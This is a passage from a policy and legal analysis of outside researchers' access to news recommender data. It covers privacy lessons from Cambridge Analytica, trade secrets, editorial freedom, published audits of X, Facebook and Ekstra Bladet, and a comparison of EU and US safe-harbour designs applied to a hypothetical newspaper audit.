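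In 2014 Facebook was phasing out a developer interface that let apps collect data about a user's friends as well as the user. Existing apps had a year to adjust. Cambridge Analytica wanted the friends' data for its work on US election campaigns but had no existing app, so it approached David Stillwell, a Cambridge academic whose personality quiz had collected a large dataset for research. Stillwell refused, citing data protection. Aleksandr Kogan, another academic with links to the university, offered to do the work with his own app.

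Cambridge Analytica's staff helped Kogan set up a company, which signed a contract with the consultancy and changed the app's name and terms. A survey firm paid up to about 320,000 people less than a dollar each to log in through Facebook and take a personality test. Unless privacy settings prevented it, the app also collected their friends' names, birth dates, cities, tagged photographs and liked pages. Facebook estimated that the app had reached the data of about 87 million people, or roughly 270 for each person who took the test. Kogan's company used the test answers and likes to predict how people would vote, including friends who had never seen the test.

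The data then spread. The ICO (2020) told Parliament that it had found data in personal Gmail accounts and on servers, with "little thought for effective security measures". There was evidence that people had shared data with Cambridge Analytica's staff, another company and two universities. Facebook had asked Cambridge Analytica to delete the data after press reports in 2015, but Cambridge Analytica did not delete all of it promptly. The ICO fined Facebook £500,000, the legal maximum at the time, partly for failing to make suitable checks on apps and their developers.

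DSA-style vetting would have made this much harder. Kogan would have had to disclose his funding and show that he was independent of commercial interests, which he plainly was not, because he had a contract with a political consultancy. A reviewer should also have asked why a personality study needed data about millions of people who had not taken part. But vetting is not enough, because applicants can lie.

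Secure access would have helped even if Kogan had lied. If he could have analysed the data only on a controlled computer, he could not have emailed them to anyone. Somebody would also have had to check any results he took out of the system, because Cambridge Analytica wanted predictions about named individuals, which would have been harmful even without the raw data.

Kogan's case therefore counts most against immunity without prior approval, as in the Knight Institute's draft. He would not have qualified, since he used the data for another purpose and much of it was not public. But a court would have established this only after the data had spread. The Institute can reply that its draft covers only public information and advertisements, so an honest researcher relying on it would hold data that is much less sensitive.

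Privacy is also a reason not to shield platforms from liability for sharing data. If a platform is immune and the university that leaked the data cannot pay, the reader bears the loss. A legislature could reduce this problem by keeping platforms liable for careless transfers and requiring universities to carry insurance. The objection to forcing platforms to share data is weaker when a regulator imposes safeguards, but readers still lose the option of choosing a service that refuses to share their data.

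### Trade secrets and confidential access

A ranking system's features are the inputs it uses to score an item, such as how long readers spent on similar articles. A firm may have spent years finding out which features work. Its experiment results are also valuable, because a rival that saw them could skip the approaches that failed. Even an impression log could help a competitor train a model that imitates the original.

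The EU's Trade Secrets Directive and the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, both from 2016, protect information that is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Under both laws, a competitor may discover the same information independently or work it out by studying a product, but may not obtain it by improper means, or use or disclose it in breach of a duty of confidence.

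An auditor who uses test accounts to find that a feed favours video is therefore unlikely to have taken a trade secret. But the EU's protection for studying a product does not apply to someone under a valid legal duty not to acquire the information, and a contract could create that duty. In the US, an appeals court held in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020) that scraping an insurance database on a huge scale could be improper even though anyone could look up the individual quotes.

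A trade secret normally keeps its legal protection when it is shared in confidence. Companies routinely show secrets to contractors who have agreed to protect them, and a newspaper can do the same with a university. The agreement should identify the confidential material, limit who sees it and require secure storage. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), however, the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, and that disclosing one to people with no duty of confidence extinguishes the owner's right. A law that made firms publish their ranking weights could therefore oblige the government to compensate them. Confidential access for a few researchers poses much less risk.

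A harder problem is that the findings themselves may reveal part of a trade secret. If researchers discover that a newspaper's system penalises long articles, the newspaper could claim that the penalty is a secret ranking feature and object to publication. The EU Trade Secrets Directive has exceptions for freedom of expression and for revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who report suspected violations in confidence to the government or a lawyer, but this protection does not cover publishing an academic paper. A contract should therefore keep the ranking formula confidential while allowing researchers to publish its effects on readers.

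This objection supports secure access and confidentiality, but it does not justify withholding all data about experiments. The DSA already lets platforms ask for changes to a data request if the request would expose trade secrets. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) reports that the shopping platform Zalando includes A/B testing in its public catalogue of data for researchers. Firms still bear some risk that no contract removes, because a researcher who later joins a competitor will still know what she learned.

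### Editorial freedom

A newspaper exercises editorial judgement when it decides which story to put first, and using software to carry out that decision does not obviously change this. Forcing the newspaper to hand over records of such decisions could affect its choices. An editor might hesitate to promote an investigation into a minister if officials could later order the newspaper to explain why it featured the story prominently.

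In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's curation of its feed as expression protected by the First Amendment, but left open how the Constitution applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Most newspapers have a stronger claim to protection than such feeds because their editors commission the articles and write rules that constrain the recommender.

The closest precedent for newspapers is *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019). Maryland had required online services, including newspaper websites, to publish information about political advertisements and keep records for state inspectors. A federal appeals court ruled that the state could not enforce these requirements against the newspapers that had sued. A state that could not demand those records would struggle to justify demanding a log of everything a newspaper recommended.

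In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court also sided with a platform, X, against a California law that required large social media companies to report to the state's attorney general on how they moderated content, including any definitions they used for categories such as hate speech. The court applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, and found that the law went further than necessary. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press had supported X, warning that a similar New York law would also cover news organisations' websites.

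The ruling may still allow states to require some disclosure to researchers. The judges suggested that a state might require a company to disclose a sample of removed posts without explaining why it removed them. An impression log is similar, since it records what happened without requiring the company to give an opinion. The ranking summaries in PATA, the US bill on platform data, look more vulnerable to a legal challenge because a platform would have to describe the goals behind its system. But Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, doubts that the judges' suggestion helps much, because the court acknowledged that its alternatives might be unconstitutional too.

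Editorial decisions are not wholly exempt from scrutiny. In *Herbert v. Lando* (1979), the Supreme Court let a libel plaintiff question a television producer about his editorial thinking. But the plaintiff alleged a specific harm, which an academic studying a newspaper's recommender would seldom be able to do.

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows interference with the press only if it is lawful and necessary in a democratic society. In *Sanoma Uitgevers v. the Netherlands* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against an order for a magazine to surrender photographs, because Dutch law lacked adequate safeguards such as independent review beforehand. The case was about protecting journalists' sources, which a reading log rarely identifies. But a newspaper could argue by analogy that no regulator should obtain its editorial records without a similar review.

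Article 10 also supports the opposite argument. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek point out that it makes states the "ultimate guarantor" of media diversity, so they must do more than refrain from censorship. Governments have traditionally met this duty through subsidies, public broadcasters and limits on media ownership. Since recommenders now influence which views people encounter, van Drunen and Vrijenhoek argue that governments should also support the creation of datasets for building recommenders that offer more diverse news.

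This is a good argument for public funding, but it does not give researchers a right to a newspaper's records. A state could pay publishers to prepare data for independent research, which would serve diversity without forcing them to participate. A duty to share data is easier to defend if it is limited to the largest platforms, because they mostly rank other people's work and have far larger audiences than newspapers do.

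Editorial freedom is an argument against forcing companies, especially newspapers, to share their recommender logs, but not against immunity. A law that protected a newspaper from liability for voluntarily sharing its log would leave its editors as free as before.

### The claim that researcher access serves censorship

Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee have argued since their first staff report, *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025), that the DSA makes platforms censor Americans. *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026) extends the argument to researchers, calling them "misinformation pseudoscientists" and objecting to the European Commission's use of the DSA's rules on researchers' access in its decision against X.

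The Commission treats misinformation as a possible systemic risk, which platforms would have to reduce. Research that finds misinformation on X could therefore lead X to remove or demote lawful posts. Most large platforms use one set of content rules worldwide, so a European demand can affect what Americans read. The Committee cites internal documents showing that TikTok changed its global guidelines to comply with the DSA. It also objects that the Commission expects X, under a European law, to give American data to researchers anywhere in the world.

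In *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe's €120 million X Decision*, Jackson and Szóka (2026) reply that the fine was not about the content of anyone's posts. They cite a letter in which more than 30 legal experts state that the DSA neither makes speech illegal nor lets the Commission punish lawful speech. They add that the access dispute was over public posts, which X sells to paying customers. Marsh and Seiling likewise correct the Committee's claim that researchers sought "back-end" data.

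These replies answer the complaint about the fine better than they answer the wider argument. Jackson and Szóka accept that American data could in theory fall within the DSA. Regulators can also use researchers' findings to press for changes in moderation. But the TikTok documents concern pressure from regulators and do not show that researchers' access to data caused the changes.

Access could also help people who suspect censorship. If a platform is demoting conservative news outlets, its logs are the best place to find the evidence, and a researcher with a right to see them would not have to rely on leaks. PATA has a Republican co-sponsor, so support for access is not limited to one party.

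The Committee therefore objects mainly to the power to demand moderation, not to compelled access or immunity. Its objection still gives lawmakers a reason to move vetting from the authorities that enforce the DSA to an independent body, because it would then be harder to claim that regulators choose researchers to justify their policies.

Researchers also face political pressure that none of the proposed safe harbours would prevent. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), a House subcommittee subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied disinformation, on the theory that its research was censorship. Under pressure from that inquiry and private lawsuits, the Observatory lost its funding and leadership and wound down.

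In May 2025 the State Department announced visa restrictions on foreigners it considered responsible for censoring Americans. After the Commission fined X that December, the department barred five people from the United States, including Imran Ahmed, whose Center for Countering Digital Hate had earlier defeated X's lawsuit over scraping. Ahmed was a lawful permanent resident and had to go to court to prevent his detention. Some foreign members of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research narrowed their research or stopped speaking publicly.

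The court suspended the policy on July 14, 2026, finding that it probably discriminated against people for their views. The Knight First Amendment Institute's case page, *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, lists a further order on November 4 that clarified the suspension in the Coalition's favour. The litigation continues. An audit team with foreign members may therefore decide that the work is too risky, even if it has a complete defence against a platform's lawsuit.

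### Firms that choose their auditors

When sharing is voluntary, a firm can influence research without bribing anyone or altering the data, because it can choose researchers it likes and questions it does not mind. Academics who want access again have a reason to avoid embarrassing the firm, and those who expect to be refused may never ask. The ICO's 2018 investigation found that Facebook had paid for academics' travel and met them frequently, and that many later joined the company. This does not prove that their research was wrong, but it makes their independence harder to trust.

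Publishers' choices can also shape research when researchers have no personal ties to them. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek examined the public datasets that academics use to develop news recommenders. The Danish tabloid *Ekstra Bladet* released six weeks of data from 2023, chosen to avoid elections and holidays, when readers might behave unusually. That choice makes sense for testing software, but auditors most want to know what readers see during elections. Researchers working directly with the newspaper had already found that its recommender led readers to consume more soft news during a Danish election.

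The dataset also came with a contest. The organisers said they wanted to address both technical and normative challenges, but they chose the winner mainly by how well a system ranked clicked articles above unclicked ones. The entries focused only on accuracy. Microsoft's dataset from MSN News has been even more influential. It appeared in 98 (57%) of the 171 technical papers from 2022 to 2024 that built and tested a news recommendation model.

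Legally requiring platforms to share data reduces this influence but does not remove it. Annabell studied ten submissions on the DSA's access rules, covering 15 of the 25 designated services. Amazon and Booking.com wanted "data" to mean only raw quantitative datasets, X objected to giving access to raw data, and Meta opposed any duty to create new data. The platforms also write their own data catalogues, and a narrow catalogue could discourage applicants from asking for internal documents.

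Defenders of voluntary access can fairly say that a cooperative firm will often explain its systems, fix errors in the data and run experiments that outsiders cannot. The *Ekstra Bladet* collaboration shows that such work can produce results unflattering to the firm. Meta's partnership with academics on the 2020 US election is a much larger example. Banning voluntary sharing would lose these benefits and leave newspaper audits with little besides data collected without the publisher's help.

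An independent review body, like the one EDMO's working group recommended, would preserve more of the value of broader access. Lawmakers could grant immunity for sharing data only to organisations that let that body choose the projects. Otherwise, a newspaper could receive legal protection for giving data to a friendly academic while refusing the same data to a critical one.

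## What audits have found with outside collection and with company data

Suppose a quarter of the articles that a newspaper publishes are about politics, and an auditor wants to know whether its recommender shows readers more politics than that or less. One morning, the recommender shows a group of readers 1,000 items:

| | Items shown | Items clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 400 | 8 | 2% |
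| Other | 600 | 72 | 12% |
| Total | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |

An auditor with only the click data would see that 10% of clicks went to political stories and conclude that the recommender plays down politics. The impression log supports the opposite conclusion, because 40% of the items shown were political and readers skipped most of them.

The auditor cannot correct the click data without the log. If *p* is the political share of the items shown, and *c* and *d* are the click rates for political and other stories, then

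political share of clicks = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

To calculate *p* from clicks, the auditor needs both click rates, and each rate is clicks divided by impressions. The error can also be in the other direction, because among readers who love politics, clicks would overstate how much of it the recommender shows.

Supporters of safe harbours disagree about where researchers should get records of what readers were shown. The Knight Institute's immunity would help researchers build their own records, while the Dagstuhl manifesto asked news organisations to share theirs. The audits published so far suggest that data collected from outside the company is enough to show what a public page contains and how two feeds differ on average. Such data is much less useful for detecting small effects across a whole readership, and it seldom explains why a system ranked one story above another.

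### An early audit of Apple News

*Auditing News Curation Systems* (Bandy and Diakopoulos, 2019) studied Apple News, an aggregator that comes with the iPhone. At the time, Apple's editors chose the Top Stories and an algorithm chose the Trending Stories.

The researchers measured how much the app personalised its selection for real users, and used test accounts to isolate the effect of particular variables, such as location. They then scraped the app for two months using a simulated iPhone. They found very little personalisation in Trending Stories and no adaptation to location, so the simulated phone recorded roughly what everyone else saw. The editors' section drew on more diverse sources and carried more news about policy and international events, while the algorithm selected more stories about celebrities and entertainment.

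The findings describe an old version of the app, but the method is still a good model. Before relying on a scraper, the auditor has to check with real users that everyone sees much the same page. Even then, the auditor cannot tell from the scraped data how many people saw each story.

### Experiments on X

In 2023, Twitter let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so researchers could compare the two without the company's help. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compared both feeds for the same real users at the same time, shortly before Twitter became X. Each user followed the same accounts in both feeds, so the differences came from the algorithm, which concentrated attention on fewer accounts and gave a disproportionate share to Elon Musk, the platform's owner.

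Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested how the feed affects users. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned active US users to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample is the 4,965 people who finished. Some participants also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. These showed that the algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts by traditional media.

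Switching to the algorithmic feed made people who had previously used the chronological feed 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people keep following the activist accounts they found through the algorithm.

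This is the best evidence that outside collection can be enough. The team established that a major platform demotes traditional news outlets, and measured a political effect, without any data from the company. But the finding about news comes from a small group, all on desktop computers. The extension had 784 users at the start and 599 at the end, about one in eight of those who completed each survey.

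An extension can also change a feed. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which *Science* published in 2025, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used one to intercept the main X feeds of 1,256 Americans over ten days in 2024. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts down for some people and added more of them for others. People who saw fewer warmed towards the other party by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more cooled by 2.5 degrees.

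The study also shows how easily recruitment can distort an estimate of exposure. In the first three days, 32% of the posts that participants viewed were about politics or social issues, but the team had admitted only people whose feeds contained at least 5% of such posts. The average before that filter was 17%. The filter suited an experiment on political hostility, but an auditor who quoted 32% as the political share of X's feed would greatly overstate it.

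Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran the largest of these experiments. They used an extension that altered feeds to compare five alternative rankings with the platforms' own, in a sample of 9,386 desktop users of X, Facebook and Reddit, for six months around the 2024 US election. One ranking added posts from 95 credible and ideologically diverse news sources, so that news made up as much as 15% of the feed. It slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties, by 0.044 standard deviations, but did not significantly improve people's knowledge of the news. Auditors therefore can't assume that adding news to a feed leaves its users better informed.

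The extension recorded 196 million items and when each one came into view on the screen, which amounts to an impression log built from outside. In that respect it was better than the internal log that Park audited, which did not record when items came into view.

Its weakness is again the sample. Stray and colleagues recruited participants through market research firms, and 62% were Democrats or leaned that way. The extension also did not work in mobile apps, where most people use social media. The same method would miss most readers of a newspaper whose audience mainly uses its app.

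It is unclear whether the US proposals would protect these experiments. The Knight Institute's draft and PATA would give immunity to people who collect information. An extension that deletes, adds and reorders posts does more than collect, so a platform might argue that the immunity does not cover it.

### What outsiders could not explain

*Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) found that X's default feed showed more content from the far-right AfD than from any other party. It compared how often 436 politicians from eight parties appeared in the feed with how often they posted. Some of the imbalance probably arose because posts by AfD politicians attract more likes and reposts, and the algorithm favours such posts. The study attributes the rest to unknown factors related to party affiliation. X's internal scores for those posts could help identify these factors.

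According to the study, X by then ranked both of its feeds by algorithm, although the second still favoured recent posts from accounts the user followed. Outside researchers had relied on a chronological feed as their comparison, and a platform can withdraw such a feed at any time.

*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) analysed 5.2 million Facebook posts by 40 US news organisations and the 7.9 billion reactions to them. It concluded that changes to the feed had substantially reduced the visibility of news. But reactions, like clicks, are a flawed measure of visibility because they also fall when the people who see a post lose interest.

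The researchers checked for other explanations and found that the organisations were posting about as often as before, news sharing had not fallen on other platforms, and traffic to major outlets' own websites had not declined in parallel. A change in the feed is therefore the most likely cause. Facebook could settle the matter with just the number of people who saw each post.

### Ekstra Bladet and the 2022 Danish election

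The Danish tabloid *Ekstra Bladet* has close to a million daily users and more than 20 million impressions a day, according to *RecSys Challenge 2024* (2024). *Algorithmic agenda-setting* (Einarsson, Helles and Lomborg, 2024) describes a controlled experiment on the site's recommenders during Denmark's 2022 general election, in which 63,721 readers received personalised recommendations and a control group of 16,051 did not.

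Einarsson and colleagues found statistically significant but small effects. Besides the shift towards softer news, readers who received recommendations encountered less diverse topics, political actors and issues. Part of this came directly from the reordering of articles, and the rest came from changes in how people used the site.

An outside team would have struggled to find either effect. If half the readers in each group see a political story on a given day, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 0.9 percentage points with groups as large as *Ekstra Bladet*'s, but about 8 points with 600 volunteers split evenly. A study with that many volunteers would usually miss a real difference of 2 or 3 points. Test accounts have less random variation because the auditor controls their behaviour, but they can't show how a recommender changes real readers' habits.

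Small effects still matter in an election because they add up over a large audience. No single reader will notice if a recommender consistently shows one party leader slightly more than another. Einarsson and colleagues warn that such effects are hard to discover and want better methods for monitoring them.

*Ekstra Bladet* cooperated by choice. Its publisher had started a research project on AI in the media with support from a Danish public innovation fund. Copenhagen Business School's *Danish media take control of AI through the PIN project* lists the University of Copenhagen's communication department among the partners. An immunity for outside collection would not have produced this study, and neither would the DSA's right to platform data, which does not cover newspapers.

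### Preferences, recommendations and clicks in one app

Park's audit of a mobile news app, published in October 2026, found that the largest category made up 37% of logged recommendations but 69% of clicks, a gap like the one in the invented example at the start of this section. The recommendations look fairly varied but the reading looks narrow, so a company could report whichever figure suited it.

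Part of that gap exists because the data contain 95,143 recommended items but only 17,512 clicks, and someone who clicks three times cannot cover more than three categories. Park therefore drew a random sample from each user's recommendations, equal in size to the number of articles the user had clicked, and compared the sample with the clicks. The comparison used normalised entropy, which is 0 when everything falls into one category and 1 when the items are spread evenly across the categories present.

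Before this adjustment, the average gap in entropy was 0.288. The adjusted gap was 0.032 among people with at least five clicks and close to zero among those with at least ten. But among the 251 people with the fullest records, clicks were still more concentrated than recommendations when measured by the sum of the squared shares of each category. Readers did narrow the range of news they read somewhat, though much less than the unadjusted figures suggest.

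Most reading did not appear to come through the recommender, so an audit of the recommender alone would have missed most of what people read. Headline sections accounted for 65% of clicks. Where Park could compare a click with a list of recommendations from the same day, the article was on the list 11.3% of the time, compared with 9.1% expected from the articles recommended to all users that day.

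The app also asked users about their interests. For 77% of them, the category they clicked most was one they had named. When Park shuffled the stated interests among users at random, the figure was still 62%. Many people share a few popular interests, so a platform can seem closely tailored to its readers even with little information about them.

These comparisons required company data, because no outsider can link a reader's stated interests to everything the app recommended and the reader opened. But the audit was observational, so it cannot show that the recommender caused anyone to read a particular story. Park released the code and aggregate tables, so outsiders can at least check the method.

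### Meta's 2020 election studies

Before the 2020 US election, Meta agreed to work with outside academics on a set of experiments with Facebook and Instagram users who had consented. One replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for three months. Another removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. Another, with 23,377 Facebook users, reduced the content some of them saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third.

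The changes altered people's feeds considerably. According to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024), the chronological feed contained less uncivil content but more political and untrustworthy content, and removing reshares reduced exposure to political news, particularly from unreliable sources. None of the three experiments had a measurable effect on polarisation.

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi and colleagues disputed how readers should interpret the chronological-feed experiment. While the experiment was running, Meta made temporary emergency changes to Facebook's ranking after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. These changes reduced misinformation in the control group, which used the ranked feed. Readers of the study could therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal algorithm protects users from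 misinformation better than a chronological feed does.

Despite this objection, the experiment's comparison is sound for the weeks it covered, because Meta's partners assigned people at random and both groups used Facebook at the same time. It is a poor guide to other periods because the ranked feed was not in its usual state. It is harder to judge whether the emergency measures also affected the results on polarisation.

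An auditor who works with a firm's data needs a dated record of changes to the ranking system as well as the logs. Without one, she may attribute the effects of a temporary rule to the ordinary algorithm. Continuous data collection by outsiders can reveal a sudden change that the firm did not mention, just as the NYU Ad Observatory found political advertisements missing from Facebook's archive.

Gauthier and colleagues give another reason for caution about Meta's results. Meta's chronological-feed experiment tested what happens when people leave an algorithm they have used for years. As in Meta's experiment, leaving the algorithm on X had no significant effect on political attitudes, but joining it did. The studies covered different platforms and years, so the X result does not prove that Facebook's feed changed people's politics. It does show that privileged access cannot make up for testing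 only the effect of leaving an algorithm and not the effect of joining it.

### The public datasets

Most academics who work on news recommenders have never had access to a company's live system. They use datasets that a few companies have released. Of the 171 modelling papers that van Drunen and Vrijenhoek reviewed, 98 used Microsoft's MIND, 31 used Adressa (from a Norwegian newspaper), 9 used *Ekstra Bladet*'s EB-NeRD and 6 used the Brazilian dataset Globo. Another 32 used data that nobody outside the project could obtain.

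| | MIND | EB-NeRD | Adressa | Globo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | MSN News | *Ekstra Bladet*, Denmark | *Adresseavisen*, Norway | G1, Brazil |
| Period | October 12 to November 22, 2019 | April 27 to June 8, 2023 | January to March 2017 | October 1 to 16, 2017 |
| Users | 1 million | 1 million | 3 million | 314,000 |
| Articles | 160,000 | 125,000 | 48,000 | 46,000 |
| Includes items shown but not clicked? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
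| Information about readers | Earlier clicks | Earlier clicks, subscription and postcode; age and gender for a few | Location and device | Location and device |

None of these periods included an important election. Only about 30% of the articles in MIND, and 28,000 of the 125,000 in EB-NeRD, belong to a news category. The rest cover subjects such as sport, food and lifestyle.

The datasets also give little detail about the articles. MIND labels all political stories "politics", so a researcher would have to infer from the headline or summary which party a story concerned. By May 2025, the links in MIND and Adressa to the full articles no longer worked. Only EB-NeRD includes the text, and none of the four datasets records the viewpoints in the articles.

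It is equally hard to study how readers change. Only 6.7% of EB-NeRD's users were logged in. In MIND, 20% of visits came from people who had used the site five or more times, which van Drunen and Vrijenhoek attribute to user identifiers that reset after 24 hours. EB-NeRD gives a gender for 7% of users and an age group for 3%, too few to tell whether young and old readers received different news.

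### Why a dataset is more useful for building than for auditing

A dataset from 2019 works well for developers who want to know which of two recommender models predicts clicks better, because they can test both on the same readers and articles, and other researchers can repeat the test. It doesn't matter much for this comparison that MSN has since changed its site.

An auditor is interested in a particular system at a particular time. During the 2022 election, *Ekstra Bladet* used two recommendation methods that researchers had developed on public datasets, but it trained both on its own readers' behaviour. An auditor who ran the same methods on the MIND dataset would be testing a recommender that had learned from American readers of a different site and lacked any rules the newspaper's editors had added.

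A released log can support a limited historical audit. With EB-NeRD, a researcher could calculate how much sport or crime news *Ekstra Bladet* showed its readers in those six weeks of 2023. But she could not use the log to run an experiment, find out which candidate articles the system left out, or study another period, such as the week before an election.

Better public datasets would only partly solve this, because the details auditors most need, such as long reading histories linked to age or location, are too revealing to publish. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek accept that leaving such details out of the MIND dataset was good for privacy.

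### Which data each audit question needs

| Audit question | Data needed | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Which stories did a public, unpersonalised page show, and in what order? | Repeated copies of the page | Anyone who scraped it at the time |
| Does the selection respond to a reader's location, stated age or habits? | Feeds from test accounts that differ in one respect | The researcher who runs the accounts |
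| Does an algorithmic feed show less news than a chronological one? | Both feeds for the same users at the same time | Volunteers, if the platform offers both feeds |
| How much political news did the recommender show to its whole audience? | Full impression log and a description of each article | The firm |
| Did different groups of readers get different news? | Impression log linked to readers' characteristics | The firm; volunteers can supply a small sample |
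| Did recommendations change what people read on a newspaper's site? | An experiment with a control group, plus logs of impressions and clicks | The firm |
| Did a feed change people's political attitudes? | An experiment with surveys before and after | Researchers and volunteers, with or without the firm |
| Why did the system rank a story low? | The list of candidates, their scores and the editorial rules | The firm |
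| Did the ranking system change during the study? | A dated record of changes, checked against continuous outside collection | The firm and outside researchers |
| Which of two new models predicts clicks better? | A fixed set of past impressions and clicks | The public, through released datasets |

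## Each design applied to one newspaper's recommender

Under every design now in force, a newspaper that gives its impression log to a university takes on some liability for sharing it. A careful contract reduces the risk. A very large platform in the EU comes closer to avoiding this liability, because a regulator can order the platform to share. A hypothetical audit makes the differences easier to compare.

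### The audit

A regional newspaper has 600,000 monthly readers, including 50,000 subscribers who log in. Its front page shows 30 stories. Editors choose the top six, and a recommender selects the other 24 based on what each subscriber has opened before. The site also has news videos and a comment section. A university team suspects that subscribers who mostly read sport see little about politics, and wants to check this over the eight weeks before a regional election.

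The team asks the newspaper for:

- the impression log for a random sample of 10,000 subscribers, with codes instead of names
- each subscriber's age band and district
- the text and topic of every article the recommender could have chosen
- the editors' rules for the recommender, and a dated record of changes to it.

If each subscriber visits five times a week, the log will contain 10,000 × 40 × 24 = 9.6 million impressions. The team will publish an open-access paper that names the newspaper and gives the political share of the front page for each group of readers, with no group smaller than 100. It will release its analysis code but no articles or reading histories. The newspaper will have three weeks to point out personal data or trade secrets in the draft, but it will not be able to veto publication.

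If the newspaper refuses, the team plans to buy 40 subscriptions, each in the name of a real colleague, and use software to read politics on half of them and sport on the other half. It can then test whether reading habits change the front page. In addition, 300 volunteers will install a browser extension that saves the headlines on their front pages. This sample is too small to reveal much about particular groups, because dividing it by four age bands and five districts would leave about 15 people in each combination.

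### If the newspaper supplies the log

In the EU, the newspaper's main risk is a privacy claim from a subscriber. The claim should fail if the newspaper has a legal basis for sharing the data, handles it properly and can rely on a national research exemption for data about political opinions. Without that exemption, the newspaper would need explicit consent from each of the 10,000 subscribers. Subscribers can also sue the university.

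A second risk is that the newspaper may have no right to share news agencies' text with the team. Instead, the newspaper can send a link to each agency story, and the team can copy the text from the website as a subscriber, under the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining for research. The team would have to start copying when the study begins, before any stories disappear from the website.

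In the US, subscribers generally have fewer grounds to sue over the sharing. The newspaper's exposure depends on its own privacy policy, state law and a few narrow federal statutes. One of those statutes, the Video Privacy Protection Act, lets consumers sue a company that reveals which videos they watched, with damages of at least $2,500 each. If the log named 10,000 subscribers who had watched news clips, the claims could reach $25 million. Courts have disagreed about which subscribers the Act protects, but the newspaper can avoid the question by removing the videos from the log. The log's use of codes instead of names already reduces the risk.

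The newspaper's consent also removes most of the team's own legal risk in both places, because the newspaper would have little basis to sue over access it agreed to.

### If the team collects the data itself

An EU newspaper that refuses to help can do little in court to stop the team. The mining exception covers the team's copies and overrides a ban on scraping in the subscription terms. The accounts use real names, so they break no rule against false names, but the newspaper might object to software reading on a colleague's behalf. The newspaper can also install a bot-blocker, which the exception does not let the team bypass. The volunteers can consent to the use of their own data.

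The US team faces more legal risk. Its members accepted the newspaper's terms when they subscribed, so the newspaper can sue for breach of contract. It can add a circumvention claim if the software gets past a bot-blocker, and perhaps a computer-misuse claim if the team continues after a warning letter. Fair use probably protects the copying.

In both places, the newspaper's only exposure is to claims over what the team finds.

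The table covers both plans. "Log" means that the newspaper supplies the data, and "outside" means that the team collects it.

| Design | Claims against the team that it removes | Claims against the newspaper that it removes | Main claims that remain | Does it oblige anyone to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 512 immunity for online hosts (US, in force) | None over collection | None over the log | All those described above | A host must take down infringing material to keep its immunity |
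| Section 1201 exemptions (US, in force) | None for the live front page, which the university neither owns nor licenses permanently | None | Contract, circumvention, computer misuse | No |
| Research mining exception (EU, in force) | Log and outside: copyright and database claims over copying. Outside: contract claims over mining | None clearly | Privacy, circumvention, news agencies' claims against the newspaper | The state must act if technical barriers make the exception unusable |
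| Right to platform data (EU, in force) | None, because the newspaper is not a very large platform | None | Privacy, circumvention, news agencies' claims | No |
| GDPR code of conduct (EU, none approved for this purpose) | None, but following it is evidence of compliance | None, but a fine becomes less likely | Subscribers' and agencies' claims | Only those who sign it |
| Contract (EU and US, available now) | Log: the newspaper's own claims over agreed uses | None from outsiders, though the university can agree to share the cost | Subscribers', agencies' and regulators' claims | Only the newspaper and the university |
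| Knight Institute's draft immunity (US, not law) | Outside: all claims over collecting public information, if the comment section brings the newspaper within the draft | None | Claims over later misuse of the data | No |
| PATA and Senator Coons's narrower amendment (US, not law) | None, because both cover services built around users' posts | None | Contract, circumvention, computer misuse | No |

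An EU team auditing an unwilling newspaper is therefore better off than a US team. A willing newspaper probably risks less in the US, where fewer privacy rules apply. Nothing in the table requires either newspaper to supply the log.

### If an aggregator or a very large platform runs the recommender

Suppose the recommender belongs to an aggregator that selects from 300 outlets. Its privacy risks are much the same as the newspaper's, but it owns almost none of the articles, so it would do best to send the team links and let them collect the text from each outlet. An EU team could do this under the mining exception wherever it had lawful access to the text. In the US, the aggregator would find it harder than the newspaper to sue over a bypassed bot-blocker, because the articles belong to others. PATA would not cover the aggregator, and the EU's right to platform data might not either.

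The team's legal position changes much more if it studies a very large platform, such as Facebook. An EU team could apply for users' viewing records, since harm to elections counts as a systemic risk. If a Digital Services Coordinator approved the application, the platform would have to supply the records and could cite that duty in response to a privacy complaint. The team would also have some protection for scraping public posts.

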